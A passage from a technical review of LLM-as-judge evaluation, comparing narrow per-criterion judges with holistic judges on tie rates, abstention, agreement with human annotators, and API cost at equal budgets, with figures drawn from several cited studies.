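A developer could use the holistic judge's verdicts and have a person review the pairs on which the narrow judges tie. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that means reviewing 35 pairs in 1,000. If the reviewer always agreed with the labels, accuracy would rise from 93.6% to 94.7%, whereas reviewing 35 random pairs would add only about 0.2 points. But only about 11 of the holistic judge's roughly 64 errors per 1,000 pairs are on tied pairs, so the review would miss most of them. It would also require running all the narrow judges on every pair to find the ties.

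Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the share of tied pairs as a sign of an unreliable judge, without needing any labels. Qwen2-VL-7B ties far more often than the two Gemini models and is much less accurate. The researchers propose that developers who see a high tie rate on a trial set should change the judge, adapt the questions or call in human reviewers.

Three models are little evidence for this, and the two Gemini models contradict it. Flash Lite ties less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.6% against 3.5%), but its votes are 11 points less accurate. It may tie less often partly because it used five questions per group, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used two. Flash Lite therefore probably cast more votes on each pair, which makes ties less likely. For example, if each vote independently has a 70% chance of going to the better answer, four votes tie 26% of the time and twenty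 votes tie 3% of the time.

A low tie rate can also result from votes that repeat one another. If a judge's overall impression determines its reply on every criterion, the votes will rarely split evenly, even if that impression is often wrong. The tie rate is therefore more useful for monitoring one judge with a fixed rubric than for choosing between judges. A sudden rise would suggest that the answers have become harder to tell apart or that the rubric's questions no longer suit the task.

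### Ties between separate scores

Ties are much more common when a judge scores each answer separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Choosing the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice.

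Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, allowing ties, and checked the results against quality scores already attached to the answers.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy, ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Direct comparison leads by 20 points if ties count as half right, but by only six if they are excluded. The absolute figures for both methods are a little high because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately unhelpful answer.

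Most ties between separate scores didn't mean that the answers were equally good. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it saw them separately, although the standard favoured one. When it compared these answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

The advantage of direct comparison is less certain with more than two answers. In an exploratory test with four answers that compared only some of the pairs, direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 20.7% to 51.3%. In a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, it did worse than scoring each answer separately with GPT-4.1-mini and, in a pilot, with GPT-5.

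Coarse scores are also a problem for the sums of criterion scores that Dawes' work favours. A total over several criteria can take more values than one overall score, so it should tie less often. But breaking a tie helps only if the extra information concerns quality. Landesberg adjusted the scores of several judges using the length of each answer, which broke many ties and raised the share of the possible improvement by 2.6 points on average. The adjustment also caused a 3.7-point drop in agreement with the standard on which of two answers was better.

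A direct overall comparison therefore seems a sensible way to settle tied votes among narrow judges. The holistic judges' accuracy on SESSE's ties also suggests this.

### Abstaining to reach a chosen level of human agreement

A system can also abstain deliberately, giving verdicts only when its confidence is high enough and leaving the other cases to people. Nagl reports that this can keep agreement with human graders at a chosen level, provided the new answers resemble those used to set the confidence cutoff.

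To set the cutoff, a developer needs a sample with human labels. Suppose the goal is 85% agreement. On 200 labelled pairs above a proposed cutoff, the judge agrees with people 180 times, or 90%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 86%, so the cutoff is acceptable. If the judge agreed on 18 pairs out of 20, the observed rate would also be 90%, but the lower bound would be only about 72%. A developer who tries several cutoffs on the same sample needs a stricter calculation, because one of them may look good by luck.

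The guarantee holds on average over many cases and doesn't show that any particular verdict is right. Meeting it may also require people to judge most of the cases. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined system was as accurate as human graders.

The method also depends on a measure of confidence that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Landesberg compared three measures for a holistic judge. Asking the judge for the probability that A is better than B gave an average calibration error of 0.12, while using the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens gave 0.27. With narrow judges, the margin of the vote is another possible measure, but shared mistakes can produce a wide margin for the wrong answer. Nagl therefore recommends sending some cases to a person however confident the judge is, including answers that contradict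 themselves, solutions that the rubric doesn't cover and grades close to the pass mark.

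## What agreement with human annotators shows

A confidence cutoff set with human labels is only as reliable as those labels, and so are most accuracy figures for LLM judges. Zhang's relabelled answers showed that changing the labels can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### What a human label records

The simplest label is one annotator's overall preference in each pair, as in *PRIMEAPE*. It includes that person's tastes and mistakes. Taking the majority vote of several annotators removes some of the mistakes, but the label doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

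On graded scales, a label may be the raters' rounded average, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, and the rounding can matter a great deal. For the essays by English learners, 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns a probability for each permitted level and writes no text, scored the essays an average of 0.46 levels below the labels. If the researchers had rounded the halfway averages down, the average difference would have been no more than 0.004 levels.

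Experts can also judge each criterion separately, as T-Tech's annotators did. These labels suit single-criterion judges best, but scores on different criteria may not be independent. In HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, human scores for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. A judge could therefore match the correctness labels quite well without assessing correctness, whether the correlation comes from a halo effect or from real overlap.

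### Agreeing on the criteria but not on the winner

Suppose two people agree that answer A is more accurate and that answer B is clearer and friendlier. One cares most about accuracy and prefers A. The other weighs the three qualities equally and prefers B. Any rule that turns these criterion votes into a single winner must disagree with one of them. If people split evenly between these two preferences, the rule matches a randomly chosen person half the time, even if every criterion vote is right. A holistic judge can't do better on such a pair, because it also gives everyone the same verdict.

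*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each model gave an overall verdict and judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. The models judged each attribute in a separate call, with the answers shown in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million calls. The table shows how often two models agreed with each other, not with people. It leaves out the two smallest models, which had severe position bias.

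| Attribute readings used | Overall verdict | All 87 attributes | 20 most reliable attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that were the same in both orders | 77.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| One reading, in one order | 76.7% | 76.5% | 81.0% |

The models' apparently much higher agreement on attributes than on overall verdicts disappears with a single reading. The order check keeps only comparisons on which both models gave a definite and repeatable answer, about 30% of the total. The overall verdicts came from a single order and were not checked this way. The first row therefore compares the clearest attribute judgments with all the overall verdicts. When Cao and colleagues kept "no clear difference" as a third possible answer, agreement was lower on attributes (a kappa of 0.425) than on overall verdicts (0.491).

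Agreement was also weakest on some of the most important attributes. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate.

A small study with human raters showed a larger gap. Seven raters agreed 62.1% of the time on the better answer and 92.3% of the time on single attributes. But they saw only 23 pairs, 21 of which the researchers had picked because the models disagreed about the winner. The researchers also chose which two or three attributes to ask about for each pair, giving 55 pair-attribute combinations in all. The raters gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their attribute ratings. The study shows that people can agree on attributes and still choose different winners, but it doesn't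 show how often this happens.

### Fitting the weights to the labels

Models probably disagree partly because they weight attributes differently. Cao and colleagues found that when two models shared at least 20 order-checked attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. Position bias may explain some of these differences, since nobody checked the overall verdicts for it. But when the researchers fitted a formula to predict each model's overall verdicts from attribute judgments, the weights were stable within a model and differed between models.

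They then fitted the weights to each dataset's own labels, which came from people, from other models or from a benchmark's designers. On held-out pairs, average accuracy over the 21 models rose from 66.5% with the overall verdict to 72.0%. One dataset with unusually predictable labels accounts for part of this, and without it the average gain is 4.0 points. For four models, the researchers also tried naming the six most important attributes in the prompt for an overall verdict:

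| Judge | Overall verdict | Overall verdict, six attributes in the prompt | Six attribute judgments, fitted weights | All 87, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

This is better evidence for single-criterion calls than SESSE provided, but it applies only when their results are combined with fitted weights. Cao and colleagues didn't test an equal-weight majority, which would probably have done much worse on some datasets. Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another, so a vote for detail would help in the first and hurt in the second.

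The plain overall verdict is also a weak baseline, because it used no labels and only one order. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the four, did as well with six attributes in its prompt as with six separate judgments and fitted weights. Fitting the weights in the table used about 2,000 labelled pairs per dataset. With 32 labels per dataset, fitting weights for all 87 attributes changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.2 points.

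### Judges agree more with one another than with people

Judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's panels with graded scales. The table gives average weighted kappas for their three inexpensive LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities. The last column compares each rater with the rounded average of the others.

| Panel | Judge with judge | Judge with label | Rater with other raters |
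|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to lay questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats between personas (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

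Noisy human labels would produce the same pattern even if the judges shared no mistakes. Suppose each human rating is an item's true quality plus a random error, independent of the other raters' errors. If two raters correlate at 0.36, each correlates with the true quality at √0.36, or 0.60. Two judges that always scored an item at its true quality would agree with each other completely, but each would correlate at only 0.60 with one rater. Each would correlate at 0.79 with the average of three raters, because the raters' errors partly cancel out.

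Disagreement between raters therefore lowers the highest score a judge can reach, and averaging more raters raises it. Judges can also match the labels better than the raters match each other, as they did on four of the six panels where the comparison is possible. This is easier when the raters agree poorly, and the raters were compared with a slightly noisier target because it averaged one fewer rating.

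Some apparent errors may also be defensible verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors and found that, on the panels with several raters, 62 of 72 were on items where the raters disagreed. The LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with an expected 50.3% if errors were independent. When raters disagree and four judges give the same answer, the label may be wrong.

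### Separating noisy labels from a different standard

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, used data that can help distinguish between the two explanations. Three people independently rated each of 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated the same answers. The researchers always correlated individual ratings rather than averages, so human error lowers the judge–person correlations no more than the person–person ones.

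If judges and people measured the same quality with independent errors, the judge–person correlation would be the geometric mean of the other two. The last column adds this prediction to the reported figures:

| What the raters assessed | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Predicted for a shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |
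| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |

On task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can check, the judges come fairly close to the prediction. On the other two, judges agree with one another about as well as people do, but they agree much less with people. Noise in the human ratings can't explain that gap, so the judges must share something that people don't, such as a bias or a different idea of good language.

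On task quality, the judges' correlation with individual people is 0.418, below the 0.474 between people. Correlating each judge with the average of the three people instead raises the judges' figure to 0.519. Comparing that with 0.474 would make the judges look better than people, but only because the average is less noisy than one person's ratings.

LLM judges also agree with each other more than with humans when they choose between two answers. On 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions, the average kappa was 0.445 between two judges and 0.128 between a judge and the human label. The human labels came from a pool of 15 annotators, with no record of who gave each label, so nobody can calculate how well the annotators agreed with one another.

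### How far averaging more judges helps

If each judge's errors were its own, an average over many judges would approach the people's shared standard. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by averaging every possible subset of their five judges. They held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, which the table converts into approximate correlations:

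| What the raters assessed | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Estimated limit | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging two LLM judges is enough to beat one person on task quality. On the other two criteria, averaging five judges closes most of the gap with one person, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding more judges like these would not close the rest.

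That conclusion depends on how they extend the curve beyond five judges. They assume that each further judge adds a constant fraction of what the previous one added. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated scores, which also underlies effective votes, the gains shrink more slowly. Fitted to the hallucination figures, this formula predicts that about ten judges would match one person. Data from five judges isn't enough to tell which extrapolation is right. Under both, the gains shrink quickly, and matching one person is a modest goal, since two or three people would also do better than one.

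Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, set the harder goal of reproducing how people's answers divide. They used 1,000 items from each of three language tasks, with 100 human labels per item, and had 32 models answer each item once. For each item, they measured the squared distance between the models' answer shares and the human ones. A small random sample of the human labels would also differ from the full distribution, so the researchers could ask what sample size would differ from it by as much as the 32 models did.

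Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers. As an estimate of this split, m random human labels have an expected squared error of (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. If all the models choose the most popular answer, their squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The panel is then as accurate as about 2.1 human labels (0.54/0.26), however many models it contains.

On the three tasks, 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 human labels. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind could raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a fourth task, judging whether comments are toxic, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.5. A panel scores lower on this measure if it is unanimous where people are divided, even if it picks the majority's answer. This matters to a developer who wants to know how controversial a verdict is, but much less to one who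 only needs the most common preference.

Li and colleagues also found that models look more alike when the human sample is small. Their second measure counts how many different directions the models' errors take. On the first task, it rated the panel as equivalent to 4.2 people when all 100 labels defined the human answer, but only about 3.4 with five labels per item, even though the models' answers were the same. Chance errors in a small set of labels count against every model at once, so they look like shared mistakes.

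Neither study tested voting across different criteria. Such voting can bring the result closer to human judgments only if the criteria are the ones people care about. Checking this requires human ratings on each criterion, and most developers have only overall preferences.

### Checking a criterion against overall preferences

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI tested that shortcut. In their benchmark, a model grades long research reports on four criteria: whether the report covers the necessary points, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether its claims have citations that fully support them, and whether each citation supports its claim. The overall score is the average of the four.

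Experts first ranked reports by overall preference, with ties allowed, which gave 600 comparisons. The benchmark's overall score agreed with an expert 51.6% of the time, close to the 55.0% rate at which two experts agreed with each other. Scores on single criteria agreed with the experts' preferences only 34.5% to 47.3% of the time, which might suggest the model grades the criteria badly.

In a smaller experiment, four experts also rated the criteria themselves. The table compares the model's scores with their overall preferences and with their own ratings of the same criterion:

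| Model's score | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with the expert's rating of the same criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the necessary points | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Relevant paragraphs | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Claims fully supported | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Citations support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% |

There were only 60 comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little, but the change in the first row is far too large to be due to chance. A developer who had used overall preferences to decide which criteria to keep would probably have dropped coverage, even though the model agreed with the experts fairly well on it.

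This is partly because the experts weighted the criteria differently. One expert's preferences mostly followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. So even a valid criterion can predict the group's overall preferences poorly.

The experts' overall preferences also agreed with the benchmark's score less often when they knew the subject better. Agreement was 57.3% for questions they wrote about topics they knew intimately, compared with 65.0% for questions merely close to their field. Hwang and colleagues recommend choosing annotators who resemble the people the judge is meant to stand in for, and using overall preferences only to check how a benchmark ranks whole systems. The evidence for even that use is thin, because they compared only six systems and the rank correlation was 0.40, rising to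 0.70 without one of them.

### A fair test against people

These results suggest how to compare narrow judges with a holistic judge:

1. Have at least three people judge every pair, both overall and on each criterion. If the narrow judges can abstain, the people should be able to as well.
2. Compare each narrow judge with the people's verdicts on its own criterion.
3. Count the people's criterion verdicts by the same rule as the judges' votes, and see how often the result matches their overall preferences. If it rarely does, better narrow judges won't help, because the fault is in the criteria or the rule. T-Tech's checklists and fixed rule passed this check.
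4. Leave out one person at a time. Compare that person, the majority of the narrow judges and the holistic judge with the same remaining people.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) bases a formal procedure on the last step. The procedure needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For each item, it checks whether the judge or the left-out annotator agrees better with the other annotators. Suppose that on 100 pairs the annotator does better on 25, the judge does better on 20, and they tie on 55. The annotator is at least as good as the judge on 80% of pairs, and the judge is at least as good as the annotator on 75%.

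The developer decides beforehand how large a deficit is acceptable, given that a judge is cheaper than a person. A significance test then checks whether the true deficit is smaller than that limit. In this example, the observed deficit is 5 points, and the judge passes against this annotator if the limit is 20 points (p = 0.014, before a correction for testing several annotators) but not if it is 10 (p = 0.23). To pass the whole test, the judge must pass against at least half of the annotators. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable replacement under the chosen limit, but it may still be worse than a person.

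Calderon and colleagues recommend choosing between two judges that both pass by comparing the share of items on which each is at least as good as the left-out annotator, averaged over all annotators. The single-criterion and holistic designs can both be scored this way on the same pairs. In Calderon and colleagues' trials with six models and four ways of prompting, at least one of the 24 combinations passed on nine of ten datasets. This count is generous, since only one combination had to pass for a dataset to be included.

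The number of annotators per item matters more than the total number. In the MT-Bench data that Calderon and colleagues used, three experts compared chatbot conversations, but only about two of them judged each comparison. Leaving one out usually left only one other expert as the reference, and the experts agreed with one another only 66% of the time.

Some pairs of responses have more than one reasonable verdict, and adding raters doesn't change that. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish between asking raters for one verdict and asking them to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters think only A can reasonably win, and the other 60% think either response could. If those 60% have to choose one and all pick B because it is shorter, the majority label is B. A judge that picks A is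 then marked wrong, even though every rater would have accepted A and only 60% would have accepted B.

Allowing for several reasonable ratings can change which judge a developer picks. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate comments for toxicity, and the model that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after making this allowance. They suggest letting raters mark several answers, or adding an option such as "maybe" with instructions on when to use it.

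The problem is probably worse when comparing narrow judges with a holistic judge. The two methods should differ mostly on pairs where the criteria conflict, and people are also most likely to find either answer reasonable on those pairs. Asking annotators about these pairs the way Guerdan and colleagues do would show which of the judges' disagreements are real errors.

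## Cost, and the comparison at equal budgets

Ten narrow judges can cost from about two to ten times as much as one holistic judge, depending on the length of their outputs and whether the provider discounts repeated input. Comparing accuracy alone leaves out what else the money could buy, such as several holistic verdicts or one from a better model.

### The price of judging one pair

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Let T be the number of tokens in the instructions, the user's question and the two answers. Let C be the length of one criterion and R the length of one reply, including any reasoning. With prices p_in and p_out per token, a holistic verdict costs

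T × p_in + R × p_out

and K narrow judges cost

K × [(T + C) × p_in + R × p_out]

The narrow judges all read the same T tokens. Many providers store recently read text in a cache and charge less when another call begins with the same text. The first call then pays a price p_write to store the text, and the others pay a much lower price p_read:

T × [p_write + (K − 1) × p_read] + K × (C × p_in + R × p_out)

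As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, $20 for output, $5 for writing to a five-minute cache and $0.20 for reading from it. If the shared text has 2,000 tokens, each of ten criteria has 50 and each reply has 200, the first call writes the shared text to the cache and the other nine read it, which costs 2,000 × ($5 + 9 × $0.20) / 1,000,000, or 1.36 cents. The criteria and replies cost 10 × (50 × $4 + 200 × $20) / 1,000,000, or 4.2 cents. The table compares the total with the costs of the other designs, and of judges that reply in five tokens. The whole-rubric call writes one reply of the given length for each criterion.

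| Design | Cost with 200-token replies | Cost with 5-token replies |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic judge | 1.20 cents | 0.81 cents |
| Whole-rubric call | 5.00 cents | 1.10 cents |
| Ten narrow judges, cached | 5.56 cents | 1.66 cents |
| Ten narrow judges, no cache | 12.20 cents | 8.30 cents |

Without a cache, the narrow judges cost ten times as much as the holistic judge in both columns. With a cache, they cost 4.6 times as much if they explain their choices and about twice as much if they only name a winner. The cache makes input cheap, so most of the remaining cost is for output. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol give a similar ratio, 4.9, when the judges explain their choices.

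Judging each pair in both orders roughly doubles every figure. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait for batch processing, but this doesn't change the ratios between designs.

Whether these differences matter depends on the number of pairs. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, cached narrow judges with long replies would cost $56 and the holistic judge $12, and few companies would notice the difference. In training, if a model writes eight answers to each prompt and a judge compares all 28 pairs, judging the answers to 100,000 prompts would cost about $156,000 with narrow judges and $34,000 with a holistic one.

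### What separate calls have cost in practice

SESSE is one of the more expensive methods. Lee and colleagues report that it makes about 282 calls per pair with ten questions per group, compared with one for the holistic judge. At the Opus prices above, 282 one-letter replies would cost about 21 cents with a cache and $2.34 without one. Their strongest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did best with two questions per group. If the number of calls falls in proportion, SESSE would then make about 56 calls, which would cost 5 cents with a cache. The actual number of calls is probably somewhat higher, because choosing the relevant groups takes the same number of calls however many questions each group contains.

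Building SESSE's rubric also has a one-time cost, which includes a holistic verdict on each of the 1,985 practice pairs. A developer who changes the judge model or the subject area has to rebuild the rubric.

Separate calls look much cheaper in comparison with a whole-rubric call. Rao and Callison-Burch recorded the tokens and cost of both modes in their test of three judges on 1,021 submissions. The table gives each total for separate calls as a multiple of the total for whole-rubric calls:

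| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Input tokens | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Output tokens | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cost | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

Input rises less than the number of requests because a whole-rubric prompt, with all the criteria and fuller instructions, is longer than a single-criterion prompt. Output rises least because the judge gives a verdict and an explanation for every criterion in either mode. With separate calls, output makes up 56% of Luna's cost and 60% of Gemini's.

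The cost ratio tends to increase with the number of criteria. On the health chats, which averaged two criteria per submission, separate calls cost 1.35 times as much with Luna and 1.33 times as much with Gemini. On the whole dialogues, which had ten criteria, they cost 2.47 times as much with Gemini. Luna's highest ratio was 2.33, on the chemistry answers. DeepSeek's ratios ranged from 1.02 to 2.06, but they are less reliable because different companies hosted the model in the two runs and charged different prices. At DeepSeek's own list prices, its overall ratio would have been 1.56.

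Caching reduced the cost of separate calls more than the cost of whole-rubric calls. OpenAI served 79.7% of Luna's input tokens from its cache when the calls were separate. If every token had been billed at the ordinary input price, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its whole-rubric calls, instead of 1.82 times. No cached tokens were reported for Gemini in either mode.

A different prompt could have reduced Luna's costs further. Rao and Callison-Burch's software puts the criterion before the submission, so two calls about the same essay match only up to the criterion. The cache therefore covered the fixed instructions but almost never the essay, and OpenAI charged for the essay again with every criterion. The charge was slightly above the normal price because it included writing these tokens to a cache that no later call used. Putting the criterion last would avoid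 this, though a developer should check that the new order doesn't make the verdicts worse.

The ratio of 1.8 doesn't apply to a comparison with a holistic judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch's cheaper mode still wrote an explanation for every criterion, whereas a holistic judge writes at most one. In the Opus example, cached narrow judges with long replies cost 1.1 times as much as the whole-rubric call but 4.6 times as much as the holistic judge.

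### Waiting time

Narrow judges don't depend on one another's replies, so a developer can send all the calls at once. *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025), a blog post, tested this on answers to MT-Bench questions. A judge scored each answer on six qualities, such as accuracy and depth, either in one call or in six parallel calls. Parallel calls reduced the median waiting time by about 38%.

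The parallel calls also used far more tokens, with the median input rising from 807 to 2,751 and the median output from 518 to 1,270. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do for the Claude and GPT-6 models mentioned here, the parallel calls cost about 2.7 times as much. The experiment didn't test whether the extra writing made the scores more accurate.

Parallel calls save time by dividing up a long reply, so they save none when the holistic judge writes one short verdict. They may even be slower, because the result has to wait for the slowest call. If one call in twenty is unusually slow, ten parallel calls include at least one slow call 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, DeepSeek's typical whole-rubric call took between 6.5 and 30 seconds on the panels with graded scales, but on two of those panels at least one call in ten took over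 two minutes.

Starting all ten calls at once also loses the caching discount, because none of them can read text that another has already stored. Sending one call first lets the other nine get the discount but roughly doubles the wait. On large jobs, the provider's limit on requests per second may matter more than the speed of any one call, and narrow judges reach that limit sooner because they make more calls.

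### What the same money buys with a holistic judge

Most comparisons set many narrow calls against a single holistic call. A gain in such a test could come from the criteria or simply from the larger budget. In the Opus example, ten cached narrow judges with 200-token replies cost 5.56 cents. For about the same amount or less, a developer could have any of these:

- eight holistic verdicts from Opus 5.5, four with the answers in each order, for 5.4 cents
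- two holistic verdicts from the more capable Claude Fable 5.2, one in each order, for 4.8 cents
- one holistic verdict from Opus 5.5 with about 2,300 tokens of reasoning, for 5.4 cents

In two older tests that matched the number of calls, repeating one question did nearly as well as asking different ones. These were the test of Branch-Solve-Merge with LLaMA-2-70B and the test on general knowledge questions in *Multi-Agent Verification*. If the separate criteria had been compared with a single call instead, much of the gain from repetition would have looked like a gain from the criteria.

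Spending the money on longer reasoning is less certain to help. When Rao and Callison-Burch set their judges to high reasoning effort, Luna's cost rose by 25% and Gemini's by 108%, but no judge's overall accuracy changed by more than half a point. Those judges assessed one criterion at a time, though, and extra reasoning may help more with an overall verdict on a difficult pair.

### Repeated holistic scores on RewardBench 2

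*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) is the most detailed study of how spending more on a holistic judge affects its accuracy. Lail works for Composo AI, an evaluation company, and has published the code and data. The study used 1,753 questions on factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions and safety, each with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The judge, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. It was counted as right on a question only if the correct answer alone had the highest score.

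Lail tried averaging eight scores per answer. He also tried adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the judge what to focus on in each category. For mathematics, the focus was valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost compared with one score |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with the sentence | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
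| Average of eight, with the sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider returned several replies to the same prompt and charged for the input once. This doesn't work for narrow judges, since each needs a different prompt, but caching gives much of the same saving.

The added sentence costs almost nothing and provides part of what criteria are meant to provide. It helped most on mathematics, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. On precise instructions, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lail finalized the sentences before running any experiment, so he didn't tune them to the results. However, the benchmark supplied each question's category, and the sentence nearly stated what made an answer correct in that category. A developer with mixed requests would first have to choose a sentence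 for each request, and wrong choices would reduce the gain.

Cao and colleagues' pairwise judges also did better when the prompt named attributes. For the most accurate of the four judges, using separate calls for the same attributes gave no further improvement.

Smaller models gained more from repetition:

| Judge | One score | Average of two | Average of three | Average of five | Average of eight |
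|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Eight mini scores cost 1.2 times as much as one score from the full model and were 7.5 points more accurate. With the added sentence, mini reached 81.5%, which matched the accuracy of eight scores from the full model at about a quarter of the price. Eight nano scores were nearly as accurate as one score from the full model and cost 0.4 times as much. Most of the improvement came from the first few repetitions, and the full model got about two thirds of its gain with three scores.

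### How much of the gain comes from ties

Much of this improvement is due to the way Lail scored ties. With one whole-number score per answer, two answers often share first place, and Lail counted every tie as wrong. Averages of eight scores rarely coincide. The number of ties fell from 353 to 77, and together with the reported accuracy this gives approximate counts for all the outcomes:

| Outcome | One score | Average of eight |
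|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins | 1,240 | 1,410 |
| Tie | 353 | 77 |
| Wrong answer wins | 136 | 243 |

Averaging produced 170 more correct winners but also 107 more wrong ones. A developer who needs a winner would have to break the ties, and even a random choice would sometimes be right. If half the ties went to the correct answer, accuracy would be 81.9% with one score and 83.7% with eight, a gain of 1.8 points instead of 9.8. A random choice could do no better than half, since some ties involve three or four answers and others don't include the correct one. If a third went to the correct answer, the gain would be 4.5 points.

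Repeating a prompt should help less when a judge compares two answers directly, because such comparisons rarely tie and current models usually give the same verdict each time. Liu and colleagues found that repeating a pairwise prompt brought no improvement on average.

The best affordable model, asked for one holistic verdict in each order and told in a sentence what matters, is probably a stronger rival to narrow judges than eight plain repetitions of a holistic judge. Lail's results show that a holistic judge with one call and a generic prompt is easy to beat, but he didn't test narrow judges, so the results can't show whether narrow or holistic judges would win.

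Lail's tests also used only one family of models and short texts, with about 576 input tokens per scoring call. On longer texts, repeated replies should cost relatively less because the provider charges for the input once.

### Making narrow judges cheaper

Dropping redundant criteria saves the most calls for the least loss of information. If votes correlate at 0.4, going from ten calls to five loses only 0.3 of an effective vote. Removing near-duplicates, as SESSE does automatically, also stops the rubric from counting one concern several times. A developer with a written rubric can run all the criteria on a trial set and look for those whose votes nearly always match. But agreement alone isn't enough reason to remove a criterion, because some criteria, such as safety, may be there for the few cases where they disagree with the others.

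**Filtering by relevance** avoids calls that would end in an abstention. In the Opus example with long replies, a short extra call to list the relevant criteria would cost about 0.28 cents, and each narrow call it avoids would save about 0.46 cents. The extra call pays for itself if it removes an average of one criterion per pair. However, it may select the wrong criteria, a mistake that hurt SESSE on harmless prompts with alarming words.

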